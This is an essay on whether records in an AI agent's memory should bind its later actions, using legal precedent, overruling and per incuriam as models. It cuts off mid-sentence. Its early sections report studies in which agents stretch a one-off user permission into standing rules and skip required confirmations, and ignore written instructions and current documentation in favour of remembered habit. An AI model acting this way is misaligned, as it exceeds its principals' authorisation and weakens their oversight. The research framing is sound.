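# Legal precedent, custom and course of dealing as models for the authority of agent memory

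## What agent memory stores, and what it means for a record to have authority

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks with software tools. Agent memory is the set of records that the agent keeps after one task and can read in later ones. Suppose a company's written rule requires two reviewers for every software deployment, but the agent's memory contains records of fourteen deployments that had one reviewer each. What should the agent do about the fifteenth?

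Following the written rule is often right, but written rules go out of date. Fourteen deployments without a complaint could mean that the company dropped the second reviewer long ago and never updated the page, or equally that one engineer skipped the step once and the agent copied him thirteen times. Law has long dealt with this kind of doubt. Courts have a doctrine of precedent, contract law has rules about repeated dealings between the same parties, and labor arbitrators, who settle disputes between employers and unions, have a doctrine of past practice. How useful these are to an agent depends on what its records are and how they come to affect its choices.

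### The cycle of reading, acting and writing back

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of work from 2022 to early 2026, describes the cycle with two equations. One covers reading and acting:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, here a request to deploy the next release. The function $\mathcal{R}$ searches the memory $M_t$ for records that bear on the request and returns, say, the three most similar deployments. The policy $\pi_\theta$, usually a language model with its prompt, takes the request, those records and the current goals $g_t$, and produces an action $a_t$. The other equation covers writing back:

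$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

The function $\mathcal{U}$ produces the memory that the agent will read next time. Its inputs are the old memory, the request, the action, the environment's response $o_t$ (for example, that the deployment went through) and any reward-like signal $r_t$ (such as a passing test or a user's thanks).

So the agent's action depends on its memory and also affects what the memory holds next. If the retrieved deployments all had one reviewer and the agent asks for one again, the store ends up with fifteen such records, and the next search is slightly more likely to return only one-reviewer deployments. Du remarks that one bad write can pollute a store for many steps. Neither equation has a term for whether the action was permitted. The signals $o_t$ and $r_t$ capture how the action turned out, and a deployment that breaks the two-reviewer rule usually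 goes as well as one that follows it.

In a well-designed system, $\mathcal{U}$ also summarizes, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes. The summarizing step, consolidation, condenses a history of interactions into short stored records, and can turn a habit into a rule. Du gives the example of a customer-support agent that processes hundreds of returns and condenses them into the statement that customers who received damaged items within seven days are eligible for express replacement. Du presents this as memory working as it should, and it might be, but the agent could have produced that statement without any manager ever having adopted a seven-day limit. Du concedes that consolidation is fragile and hard to validate.

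Consolidation can also lose a rule that somebody did make. Du describes a hypothetical agent that is told on its first day never to call the production database directly. The instruction survives one round of summary but is gone by the third because it came up only once. Summaries of this kind favor what happened often over what someone said once, so they may drop a review policy that the agent read in its first week.

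### Kinds of record, and where they persist

Four kinds of stored record matter for questions of authority:

- A fact describes the world: the test server runs version 4.2.
- A preference describes what a person wants: this user likes dates in the form DD/MM/YYYY.
- An account of a past decision describes what somebody did in one case, ideally with the reason: on 3 March the agent deployed a release after one engineer had reviewed it.
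- A rule tells the agent what to do in cases that have not come up yet: one reviewer is enough.

Du's survey uses categories from cognitive science: episodic memory for concrete events, semantic memory for general knowledge, and procedural memory for reusable skills such as scripts. The semantic category is too wide here because it would include both "The test server runs version 4.2" and "one reviewer is enough". Anyone can check the first statement by looking at the server, but only someone with power over the review policy can make the second one true.

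Agents readily turn one kind of record into another. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users asked agents to stop seeking confirmation during low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. Five models each went through 120 of these sessions and could write notes for later use. Depending on the model, 69 to 94% of the notes stated a standing rule. The study compares the situations in which the original exchange warrants the behavior, $\text{sc}(H)$, with those that the note covers, $\text{sc}(m)$. A note overreaches when it covers situations outside $\text{sc}(H)$. On a five-level scale of breadth, 93% of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. Some of the users' phrasings, such as "you don't need to keep asking me", do suggest more than a single occasion, but they hardly extend to payments.

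In simulated high-stakes tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the required check in 66 to 81% of episodes when it had its notes, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35 to 58%. Without memory, both rates were below 1%. When the agents had a raw transcript of the same chores instead, which added nothing to what the user said, the rates were still 10 to 60%. An account of a past decision can therefore work as a rule even if nobody, including the agent, writes the rule down.

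*Decision Context* (2026), which describes the building of a memory system for agents, reports that agents followed stored directives more consistently than retrieved descriptions of past corrections. Together with the experiments of Liang and colleagues, this suggests that rewriting an episode as a rule tends to make it apply to more cases and influence the agent more strongly, and that neither change requires anyone's approval. But a note's wording is an imperfect guide to its effect, since ratings of a note's breadth in those experiments did not consistently predict how often the agent went wrong.

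Records also persist in more than one place. A memory store may be a text file that the agent reads at the start of each session, a searchable database or a library of scripts. Records can also end up in shared documentation. If an agent edits the team's deployment guide to read "get one approval, then deploy", employees and other agents will take the sentence for company policy, with no sign that it began as a habit. Records can also enter retraining data, which is harder still to inspect. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, distinguishes experience that people can read and edit from experience that training has absorbed into a model's parameters. The parameters contain no single entry to open and correct, so deleting a record from the store may not remove its influence.

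### Evidence, reasons and binding force

To say that a record "has authority" can mean any of three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

A record can have authority as evidence, by making it more likely that something is true or that a method works. Evidence must be accurate and relevant, but nobody has to approve it, and better evidence overrides it. The fourteen deployments are weak evidence. If each single-reviewer deployment had an independent one-in-ten chance of causing an outage, there would still be about a 23% chance of fourteen in a row without one ($0.9^{14} \approx 0.23$).

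A record can have authority in the sense that the earlier decision it describes counts in favor of deciding a similar case the same way, whether or not that decision was the best one. Two customers with the same complaint have some claim to the same answer, and colleagues plan around what usually happens. Other considerations can outweigh the earlier decision. Lawyers call this persuasive authority, meaning that the decider should weigh the source but may reject it.

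Authority can also mean that the agent must follow the record. Lawyers call this binding authority. A decider has to follow a binding source even if it thinks the source is mistaken, so a decider that follows a record only when it agrees with the result is not bound by it. Binding force has to come from a court with power over lower courts, from a contract, or from the principal (the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts).

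A record in an agent's memory can be useful as evidence without being binding. Suppose an agent has a record of successfully scheduling a meeting by listing the participants in a field called `attendees`. The record is good evidence of how the calendar service takes its input, but it doesn't bind the agent, because nobody ever required the agent to use that field. If the service renames the field to `guests`, an agent that keeps writing `attendees` is making a mistake.

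### How strongly agents repeat what they remember

Agents often make this mistake. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) named the tendency "experience-following" in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They found that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output, including its errors. An agent that answered questions about health records got 13% right when it stored every past attempt, 17% with a fixed set of examples, and 39% when it stored only attempts that matched the known answer.

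The calendar example comes from a newer and more tightly controlled experiment. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail, such as the name of a field or whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. An agent completed a task on one version and then received a similar task on the same version or, without warning, on the other. A control group had no earlier task. The services accepted outdated requests with the usual confirmation and ignored or misread the outdated part, but the agent could always search the documentation or look at what the service had stored. Six models ran 12,624 episodes in all. The main comparison, with the earlier task still in the conversation, gave these success rates:

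| What the agent could find out about the current version | No earlier task | Earlier task on the same version | Earlier task on the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of a number, but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Field names and values, in the documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Meaning of a number, in the documentation only | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Field names and values, in the tool's own definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |

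The third column is a good argument for giving agents memory, but the last column shows a drawback. Agents with an earlier success almost stopped consulting the documentation before acting (they did so in at most 6% of runs), whether or not their experience was still valid. In one run, the model noticed that the tool's definition no longer listed a field and used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

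Success after a change fell as the number of earlier tasks in the conversation grew, from 46% with one task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. Other forms of memory reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When the final task depended on information from the earlier one, an outdated version of that information lowered success by 53 percentage points with the whole conversation in view, 27 with a memory file, 20 with retrieved notes and 30 with a stored script.

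The most worrying result for the two-reviewer problem is that an agent can follow a single remembered success instead of a written rule, even when the rule is in its context the whole time. Xu and colleagues told agents in the system prompt, which sets an agent's general instructions, to check the documentation before changing any data. The agents did so in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones. When the same instruction was placed next to the request itself, every agent searched the documentation, and success rose to 99% when the documentation held the answer.

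The services were small and artificial, and the agents had no planning or checking steps beyond the basic loop. One of the six models, Qwen3.8-Flash, checked its results after every write and nearly always recovered. The study also concerns how to operate a tool, which is a matter of evidence, rather than what the agent is allowed to do.

An experiment on refund and claim decisions comes closer to the question of permission. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a written policy, a request and three past cases, and told it to apply the written criteria. The 65 requests were close calls under paraphrases of nine public policies. When the past cases were near-copies of the request, changing only their recorded outcomes from denial to approval raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 42 percentage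 points.

Some of that influence may be proper, since a similar earlier decision is a fair reason to act alike on a close call. But the model also followed decisions that the policy did not support. It approved 55% of the requests when it saw no past cases, and 74% when it saw three cases that should have been denied but were recorded as "approve". When the cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded outcomes shrank to 9 points, with an interval that reached zero. A flat requirement of two reviewers is not a close call, so the larger figure may overstate the effect in that situation.

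### Builders already speak of precedent

Some people who build these systems use legal vocabulary. *Giving an AI SOC a Memory*, a practitioner's blog post, describes agents for a security operations center, the team that investigates alerts about possible attacks on a company's computers. Before an agent judges a new alert, the system looks up earlier cases that share a hard indicator with it, such as a file hash or an internet address, and adds their verdicts and reasoning to the agent's prompt. The post describes these as "precedent it can weigh — not a rule that forces a verdict".

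In legal terms, that is persuasive authority, which is a sensible choice for a store of verdicts that may be wrong. The model may do more than weigh those verdicts, however, since Yao and colleagues found that a model reached outcomes that its policy did not support. In the post, the practitioner calls the benefit of precedent a hypothesis and warns that an old verdict might anchor the agent or teach it to escalate too much. The practitioner also puts the feature behind a switch so that the same tickets can run with and without it. The post describes this test but gives no result.

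Calling stored decisions precedent leaves most of the rules unstated. A doctrine that makes past conduct binding must first specify which conduct counts, whether any deployment with one reviewer or only one where somebody considered the matter and chose to use one reviewer. It must also specify who has to have accepted the conduct, and whether it is enough that the people in charge of the review policy could have objected and did not. Third, it must specify how far the conduct binds, such as whether fourteen deployments that were all small fixes to an internal website can justify using one reviewer for a fifteenth that changes how customers pay. Finally, it must specify whether the binding effect ends with an announcement, a single refusal, a new written rule, or only a decision by someone with the power to end it.

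## Which earlier court decisions bind, and how far they reach

Courts in England, the United States and other common law countries follow earlier decisions under the doctrine of stare decisis (Latin for "to stand by things decided"), but they don't follow everything earlier courts did. In most cases the parties agree about the law and dispute only what happened, so a finding that one driver ran a red light doesn't bind a court hearing another driver's case. According to Grant Lamond's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a decision becomes a precedent only when the court had to resolve a dispute about the law. By that test, the fourteen single-reviewer deployments would set no precedent unless somebody had considered, at least once, whether one reviewer was enough.

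A court that finds a precedent on its question must still ask whether it has to follow the court that set the precedent, what that court decided, whether the new case falls within that decision, and whether some difference between the cases justifies another result.

### The rank of the deciding court

A court must follow the precedents of the courts above it because it has no power to overrule them. A US federal district court, for example, follows the court of appeals for its region, and both follow the Supreme Court. Lower courts' decisions don't bind higher courts, so a court of appeals may decide otherwise if it finds a trial court's decision unconvincing.

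Courts differ more in how they treat their own past decisions. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) models the civil courts of England and Wales. There the UK Supreme Court may depart from its own precedents, the Court of Appeal must ordinarily follow its own, and the decisions of the County Courts, at the bottom of the hierarchy, bind no court. Appeal courts that can depart from their own precedents usually require a stronger reason than disagreement, such as the old decision being "plainly" wrong.

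Dates matter too, because a court can't follow a decision it had no chance to read. Di Florio and colleagues' model can treat two cases from the same day or week as simultaneous, so that neither binds the other.

Not every legal system gives earlier decisions binding authority. Officially, French courts don't make law. A French judgment about a civil wrong must rest on one of five short articles of the Civil Code and doesn't mention earlier cases, although lawyers regularly cite them to the court. Common law courts treat an earlier decision as part of the law, whether or not it was right, unless a court with the power to overrule it does so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that a narrower doctrine, under which only correct decisions bind, would still be useful because it would settle questions to which existing law gives no single right answer.

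The usual justifications for following precedent are equal treatment, reliance, predictability and efficiency. Two people in the same legal position should get the same answer, whichever judge hears the case. People who relied on a decision lose out if a later court abandons it. Lawyers can tell a client how a court will probably rule, and nobody has to reargue settled questions. Lamond accepts equal treatment as a reason to consult earlier decisions but not as a reason to repeat wrong ones, since the first litigant may have got more or less than the law allowed.

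### Finding the holding

The binding part of a decision is its holding, which lawyers also call the ratio decidendi. In Lamond's example, a trustee, who looks after property for somebody else's benefit, wrongfully gives some of it to a recipient who knows nothing of the wrong, and the beneficiary sues to get it back. The beneficiary argues that the recipient (i) received trust property, (ii) in breach of trust and (iii) without paying for it. The recipient replies that the trustee had the legal power to transfer the property and that she accepted it in good faith.

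If the court rules that anyone who receives trust property under conditions (i) to (iii) must give it back, that ruling is the holding. If the judge adds that a buyer who had paid the full price could have kept the property, that remark is dicta and has only persuasive authority, because the case did not involve a buyer.

Judges rarely label their holdings, and even when one does, later courts needn't keep to the exact words. They have to work out how general the holding is. In one British case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. That holding could be read to cover only drinks, everything that people consume, or any product that can injure somebody if its maker is careless. A court's stated reasons usually favor one reading.

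Without those reasons, the choice is nearly arbitrary. In the trust case, "did not pay" could mean that the recipient gave nothing, that she gave less than a reasonable price, or that the trustee could have got more on the open market. All three are true of a gift, but each leads to a different rule. The reader of a stored record has the same problem if it contains only the facts and the result of a past decision.

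### Following or distinguishing

When a new case falls within the holding, the court has to follow the precedent or distinguish it. Suppose a second recipient also got trust property as a gift, but used it as security for a loan before she learned of the breach. The court may distinguish the precedent by ruling that a recipient who relied on the gift to her disadvantage can keep the property.

A later court that distinguishes the first case must keep conditions (i) to (iii), add to them, and make a ruling that would still decide the first case the same way. The ruling about reliance meets these requirements, because the first recipient hadn't relied on the gift. A ruling that recipients in good faith can keep the property would not, because the first recipient also acted in good faith and lost.

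Theories of precedent have trouble explaining why even a low-ranking court can distinguish a decision of the highest court, although it can never overrule one.

### What a precedent contributes

Whether the second recipient keeps the property depends partly on what the first decision added to the law. The American legal scholars Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer hold that a precedent lays down a rule. The rule that people must return trust property they received as a gift covers the second recipient, so she loses unless the court can modify the rule. Schauer would let courts do so, but with a presumption against it. This account would give the most certainty, which is the usual reason for having rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that real courts distinguish cases without any such presumption, and that it is odd to let every lower court narrow a rule it has no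 power to abolish.

In Lamond's own view, the first court decided where the balance of reasons lay in one case, and later courts must treat that decision as correct. There, the breach of trust and the lack of payment outweighed the recipient's good faith and the trustee's power to transfer the property. The loan is a new fact in the recipient's favor, so the later court weighs the reasons again and she may win.

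A court that dislikes the precedent might then use any difference to avoid following it, such as that this property is land and the last was a painting. Lamond answers that the difference must give a better argument against returning the property than the first case offered. A loan can do that, but land raises no special considerations here. Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons. Lamond's account seems to fit what courts do better than the rule account does, although he also wrote the entry that compares them. His account's drawback is that nobody can be sure how the second recipient's case will turn out until a judge has weighed the loan.

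A precedent can also serve as a non-binding analogy when the reasons behind it extend to a case that its holding doesn't cover. If the first decision were only an analogy, the judge could find the loan case similar in every way that matters and still let the recipient keep the property. Some writers think a precedent binds through the principles behind it, which brings precedent close to analogy. They would ask whether the principle that protected the first beneficiary still applies once the recipient has taken out a loan. This view explains distinguishing well, but Lamond points out that it would make analogies binding too, and in practice they aren't.

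### Horty's models and the trade-secret cases

The philosopher John Horty made the idea of precedent exact enough to compute. His models describe a case by its factors, which are legally relevant facts that favor one side or the other. In the result model, as Di Florio and colleagues present it, a precedent forces the same outcome in a new case that is at least as strong for the side that won. Let $P^+$ be the set of factors that favored the winner of the precedent and $P^-$ the set that favored the loser. Let $N^+$ and $N^-$ be the factors in the new case that favor those same sides. The precedent forces its outcome when

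$$P^+ \subseteq N^+ \quad \text{and} \quad N^- \subseteq P^-$$

For the precedent to bind, the new case must have every factor that helped the winner and no factor against the winner that was absent from the precedent. The loan case fails the second condition because reliance is a new factor in the recipient's favor, so the court may decide either way. Under this model, the court does not have to judge how much the loan matters. That avoids Alexander's doubt about comparisons, but it also means that a weak new factor frees the court as fully as a strong one.

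Di Florio and colleagues apply the result model to claims that a defendant misused a trade secret. Two factors favor the plaintiff: she took security measures to protect the secret, and the defendant obtained it by deceiving her. Two favor the defendant: a competitor could learn the secret by reverse-engineering the product, and the plaintiff voluntarily disclosed the secret to outsiders.

| | Security measures (for plaintiff) | Deceived (for plaintiff) | Reverse-engineerable (for defendant) | Disclosed (for defendant) | Winner |
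|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | yes | no | yes | yes | plaintiff |
| Case 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | defendant |
| Case 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | not yet known |

In Case 1, security measures alone outweighed both of the defendant's factors. A court bound by Case 1 must therefore find for the plaintiff whenever she took security measures, because the defendant has no further factors to add, and adding the deception or removing one of the defendant's factors only helps her. This settles eight of the sixteen possible combinations of the four factors. Case 1 does not constrain the decision in the other eight, where the plaintiff took no security measures.

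Case 2 should have gone to the plaintiff as well. She had again taken security measures, the defendant had deceived her, and this time she hadn't disclosed anything. The court decided for the defendant anyway, which makes the precedents inconsistent. If Case 2 stands, then by the same reasoning as for Case 1, the defendant must win whenever the product can be reverse-engineered.

Case 3 has all four factors. Compared with Case 1, it adds the deception, so the plaintiff must win. Compared with Case 2, it adds the disclosure, so the defendant must win. The same conflict arises in all four combinations of factors that include both security measures and a reverse-engineerable product, one of which is Case 1 itself. The facts can't resolve the conflict, so courts turn to the rank and date of the decisions. Horty's models assume that the precedents were consistent to begin with, which is a strong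 assumption for an agent that stores each outcome without comparing it with earlier ones.

Horty's reason model also includes the court's reason for its decision. Let $R$ be the factors that the court gave as its reason, a subset of $P^+$. The precedent forces its outcome when $R \subseteq N^+$ and $N^- \subseteq P^-$, so the new case needs the factors in the reason but not the others that helped the winner. Suppose a court had decided Case 2 for the plaintiff and given the deception as its reason. Under the result model, that decision would help only later plaintiffs who had also taken security measures, whereas the reason model would also force a win for a deceived plaintiff who had taken none.

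A precedent reaches further when the court states its reason. For an agent this is both useful and risky, because a reason it made up after the fact would extend the reach of its record as far as the real reason would.

### Decisions with reduced force

Courts sometimes issue decisions with less authority than the court's rank would suggest. US federal courts of appeals designate most of their opinions as "unpublished". These opinions are usually available online, and lawyers may cite the recent ones, but later panels generally treat them as persuasive at most. The label lets judges decide a routine appeal without wording every sentence as a rule for future cases. The court also settles the decision's authority when issuing it, while the judges still know how much thought went into it.

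The authority of the US Supreme Court's interim orders is much less settled. These orders govern what happens while a lawsuit continues, such as whether a disputed policy stays in force. The Congressional Research Service's *The “Interim Docket” or “Shadow Docket”* describes them as temporary in theory, lasting until courts can fully consider the legal questions in the case. The Court usually issues them quickly, without oral argument and often without giving reasons. According to ProPublica's *The New Supreme Court*, in the term that ended in 2025 the justices issued more substantive decisions through interim orders than in argued cases.

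In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Court let the President remove members of two independent agencies while litigation continued. Two months later, in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), it wrote that *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" a similar request involving the Consumer Product Safety Commission. It added that interim orders are "not conclusive as to the merits" but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases". The wording is awkward, because lawyers usually use "controlled" for binding authority, while "inform" suggests something weaker.

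Justice Kagan objected in dissent that the order rested only on *Wilcox*, which the Court had barely explained, and that next time the majority would have two such orders to cite. An agent that relies on fourteen deployments, each modeled on the one before, has much the same problem.

The next day, the government relied on *Boyle* to argue that emergency orders control lower courts' decisions on materially identical requests, as Howe (2025) reports in *Trump administration urges Supreme Court to pause order requiring payment of grants*. The district judge in that case had declined to follow *Department of Education v. California*, an interim order from earlier that year, partly because the Court had granted only interim relief there. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), the Court cited *California* and granted part of the government's request.

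Justice Gorsuch wrote that the reasoning in *California* "binds lower courts as a matter of vertical stare decisis", the duty to follow higher courts. Only Justice Kavanaugh joined him. Chief Justice Roberts and three other justices distinguished *California* because the district court in the new case had also struck down the general directives behind the grant cuts. Their position still offers little support for ignoring interim orders, since a judge who thought *California* had no authority wouldn't have needed to distinguish it.

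Scholars disagree about how much weight lower courts should give these orders. McFadden and Kapoor (2026), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, argue that lower courts owe deference to the opinions that accompany the orders, and note that courts have regularly treated such opinions as precedent in recent years. They are responding to the law professor Bert Huang, who, by their account, thinks lower courts should treat the orders as signals. Each court would decide how much weight an order deserves, based partly on whether it expects to finish its own case before the Supreme Court rules on the merits.

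The justices returned to the question in *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (March 2026). The Court reinstated an injunction, pending appeal, that protected parents from California policies on concealing a child's gender transition at school. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justices Debate Emergency Docket in Parental Rights / Gender Transition Concealment Case* (2026) reproduces much of the exchange. Justice Barrett, joined by Roberts and Kavanaugh, stressed that the Court had found only that the parents were "likely" to win. She wrote that the Court must balance the "lock-in risk" of saying too much in an interim ruling against the loss of transparency from saying too little. Kagan replied that no state official or lower court would read the opinion as anything less than a final judgment on the merits. Both could be right, because Barrett was describing the status that the Court meant its opinion to have, while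 Kagan was predicting how people would use it.

Lower courts don't always give interim orders that much weight. In *Mullin v. Doe* (June 2026), Justice Alito noted that the Court had twice sided with the government, on an interim basis, over ending temporary protected status for Venezuelans, which lets people from countries in crisis live and work in the United States. Lower courts had still kept blocking the same step for other countries. After full argument, the Court held that the statute bars courts from reviewing non-constitutional challenges to these decisions. That is an ordinary holding, but on the one constitutional claim the Court found only that the challengers were unlikely to succeed. In a part of the opinion that only four justices joined, Alito called a ruling of this kind "only a predictive—not a final—decision".

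In August 2026 the Supreme Court let an executive order on mail-in voting go forward, but warned that this did not make every measure under the order lawful, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges*. Three weeks later, according to ProPublica, the Court stopped the Postal Service from imposing new rules on voting by mail. It would have been wrong to read the August order as approval of those rules.

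How far an interim order reaches also depends on whether the Court explains it. In late September 2026 the Court granted one stay with a seven-page opinion and, days later, granted emergency relief in another case with no explanation, as the law professor Steve Vladeck (2026) describes in *253. Introducing “The Court We Need”* and *254. Four Things That (Really) Bother Me About “D.V.D. III”*. A lower court can look for a holding in the opinion, but the unexplained order gives it only the facts and the outcome. In Horty's terms, the lower court can apply the result model to the unexplained order but not the reason model, so that order can control only cases at least as strong for the side that won.

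## How courts overrule a precedent

Any court can distinguish a precedent, but only some courts can overrule one. Overruling a precedent ends its binding force, even for cases with identical facts.

### Who may overrule

A higher court can overrule the decisions of the courts below it, but it can overrule itself only if its own decisions don't bind it. For the first half of the twentieth century, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, treated its own decisions as binding, so only Parliament could correct its mistakes. In 1966 it announced in a Practice Statement that it would depart from an earlier decision when it seemed right to do so. It promised to bear in mind that people had made contracts, settled property and arranged their taxes under the old law. This change did not apply to lower courts. According to *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024), the UK Supreme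 Court, which took over in 2009, follows the same policy and usually sits in a larger panel to overrule itself.

The US Supreme Court can also overrule itself, but it has told lower courts not to do so on its behalf. In *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989), it said a court of appeals should follow the precedent that directly controls a case, even if later decisions have rejected the reasons behind it. In *Agostini v. Felton* (1997), New York officials had asked a trial judge to lift an injunction that rested on a 1985 precedent about public school teachers working in religious schools. Five justices had already suggested reconsidering that precedent, but the judge refused. The Supreme Court then overruled the precedent, lifted the injunction and said the judge had been right to refuse.

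A recent example concerns *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision that let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from being fired without cause. From 2010 on, the Supreme Court narrowed that decision and questioned its reasoning. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without giving a cause, and a trial judge ordered her reinstatement. The Supreme Court had hinted in an interim order in *Wilcox* that the 1935 precedent no longer protected a member of the labor board. The federal appeals court in Washington nevertheless refused to pause Slaughter's reinstatement, citing "controlling and directly on point Supreme Court precedent" (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). It reasoned, in effect, that the precedent still applied to Slaughter because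 she served on the FTC, as Humphrey had.

In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The appeals court had still been right to follow *Humphrey's*, even though its ruling didn't last, because until then every lower court had the same precedent to apply. The drawback of this arrangement is that somebody has to lose under a rule that many people expect to be overruled, and then pay for an appeal.

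### What the US Supreme Court weighs

A justice who thinks a precedent is wrong is supposed to need a further reason to overrule it. In *Slaughter* the Court considered the quality of the precedent's reasoning, its consistency with other decisions, whether its rule was workable (meaning courts can understand it and apply it predictably), and how much people had relied on it. In other opinions, justices have also considered later developments in law or fact, which may have removed the reasons for the old decision.

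Courts also consider whether anyone else can correct the mistake. The National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions* quotes a 1932 dissent in which Justice Brandeis wrote that settling a rule is usually more important than settling it correctly. He made an exception for the Constitution, because legislatures can rarely correct the Court's reading of it. Congress can amend a statute that the Court misreads, so precedents about statutes normally get more protection.

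Howe, in *Overturning precedent on the Roberts court*, compares several recent overrulings, including *Janus* and *Dobbs*. *Janus* (2018) ended compulsory fees for government employees who don't join the union that represents them, and *Dobbs* (2022) ended the constitutional right to abortion. *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), which required unanimous juries for serious crimes, makes a useful third case because the justices divided differently. The majorities' arguments were roughly these:

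| | *Ramos* | *Janus* | *Dobbs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning of the old decision | The deciding vote rested on a theory that the Court had already rejected | It misread earlier cases | It had no basis in text, history or precedent |
| Workability | Not on the Court's list | Nobody could say precisely which union costs nonmembers had to share | Lower courts disagreed about how to apply the tests |
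| Fit with other law and later events | It had become an outlier | It was an anomaly, and public unions had grown | It distorted other doctrines, such as who may sue for whom |
| Reliance | Two states would have to retry some defendants, but liberty mattered more | Contracts would soon expire, and unions had been warned | People don't generally plan for an abortion |

Justice Kagan answered in *Janus* that 22 states had laws authorizing the fees and that thousands of contracts, covering millions of workers, provided for them. The majority didn't dispute that people had relied on the old rule, but it thought their reliance deserved little protection.

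### How far the factors constrain the Court

Critics say the factors let the justices do what they already wanted to do. An earlier report by the Congressional Research Service found overrulings hard to predict, partly because the Court has never given a complete list of factors or said how it weighs them. *A President Unbound*, an article on the *California Law Review*'s website, argues that the majority in *Slaughter* gave stare decisis little or no weight. The majority and the dissent in that case also disagreed about whether the old rule had settled the law. The majority pointed to lower-court judges who had read it in four or five different ways. According to the Congressional Research Service, Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that *Humphrey's* had already settled questions that the Court would now have to work out over time.

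The critics' best examples involve reliance. Justice Alito wrote the majority opinions in *Janus* and *Dobbs*, but in *Ramos* his dissent argued that Louisiana and Oregon had relied heavily on the old rule. Justice Gorsuch replied that the dissent had overlooked the American people's reliance on their constitutional liberties. Justice Sotomayor joined that passage, and six years later the U.S. Supreme Court quoted it against her dissent in *Slaughter*. Gorsuch's argument can defeat almost any claim of reliance, because people who want to overrule a constitutional precedent usually think it denies the public something the Constitution promises.

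Defenders reply that the Court rarely overrules its precedents. Justice Barrett has said that the Court under Chief Justice Roberts overturns about one precedent a year, compared with two and a half or three under his two predecessors. The law professor Jonathan Adler makes a similar point but concedes, as Howe notes, that the Court now hears fewer cases. Fewer cases don't explain the whole decline, because the share of rulings that overturn an earlier one has also fallen. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* reports that the share was 1.4% in the 2005–2024 terms, down from 2.0% in the twenty terms before and 2.1% in the twenty before those.

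A low rate doesn't show that the factors kept it low, however, since justices may agree with most old decisions. Better evidence comes from cases where a judge's views seem to conflict with the precedent. In *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), the Court kept a much-criticized rule against royalties on expired patents and said that error alone would not justify overruling it. Kagan wrote that opinion, and she dissented in *Ramos*, *Janus* and *Dobbs*. The factors probably restrain justices who already care about continuity, but they leave a majority that wants to overrule plenty of discretion to do so.

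### Counting overruled decisions

The Library of Congress lists overruled decisions in its *Constitution Annotated*, the government's official guide to the Constitution. Using the Library's data, Pew Research Center counts 236 decisions through the 2024 term in which the Supreme Court overruled its own precedents, fewer than 1% of its 29,202 rulings. Some overturned more than one precedent, and Pew's breakdown by age adds up to 292 overturned decisions. These had stood for about 29 years on average. Ten had lasted at least a century, and 71 had lasted no more than a decade. Pew's count doesn't include *Slaughter*, which brings the number of overruling decisions to at least 237.

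These totals are inexact. GPO's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014), a version of the official table, says that readers must sometimes deduce an overruling from the principles of related cases, so two lists may differ. In 2018, for example, Roberts wrote that history had overruled *Korematsu*, the 1944 decision that upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, but the case before him was about a travel ban.

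Even in *Slaughter*, the overruling is less clear-cut than it could be. The Court first explains that later cases had left almost nothing of *Humphrey's*, then adds: "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, we overrule it." It had applied the precedent only once, in 1958, and had spent decades narrowing it. By the Court's account, the precedent had lost most of its force long before it was formally overruled.

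### Decisions made in ignorance of binding authority

In English law, a decision is *per incuriam* (Latin for "through lack of care") if the court overlooked a statute or binding precedent that would have changed the result. Poor reasoning alone isn't enough. The Court of Appeal must ordinarily follow its own decisions, but under *Young v. Bristol Aeroplane* (1944) it may disregard one that was *per incuriam*. The court doesn't need to show that the old rule has become unworkable or outdated, because the decision was defective from the start.

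The Court of Appeal can't use the *per incuriam* exception against a higher court. In *Cassell v. Broome* it tried to disregard a House of Lords decision on that ground, and the House of Lords held that it had no power to do so. Without this rule, a lower court could escape almost any unwelcome precedent by finding something the higher court had failed to mention.

### Six precedents and one new case

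Di Florio and colleagues combine rank, date, overruling and *per incuriam* in a worked example. Their model of the English civil courts, which also supplied the trade-secret cases, says when court $c'$ can overrule a decision of court $c$:

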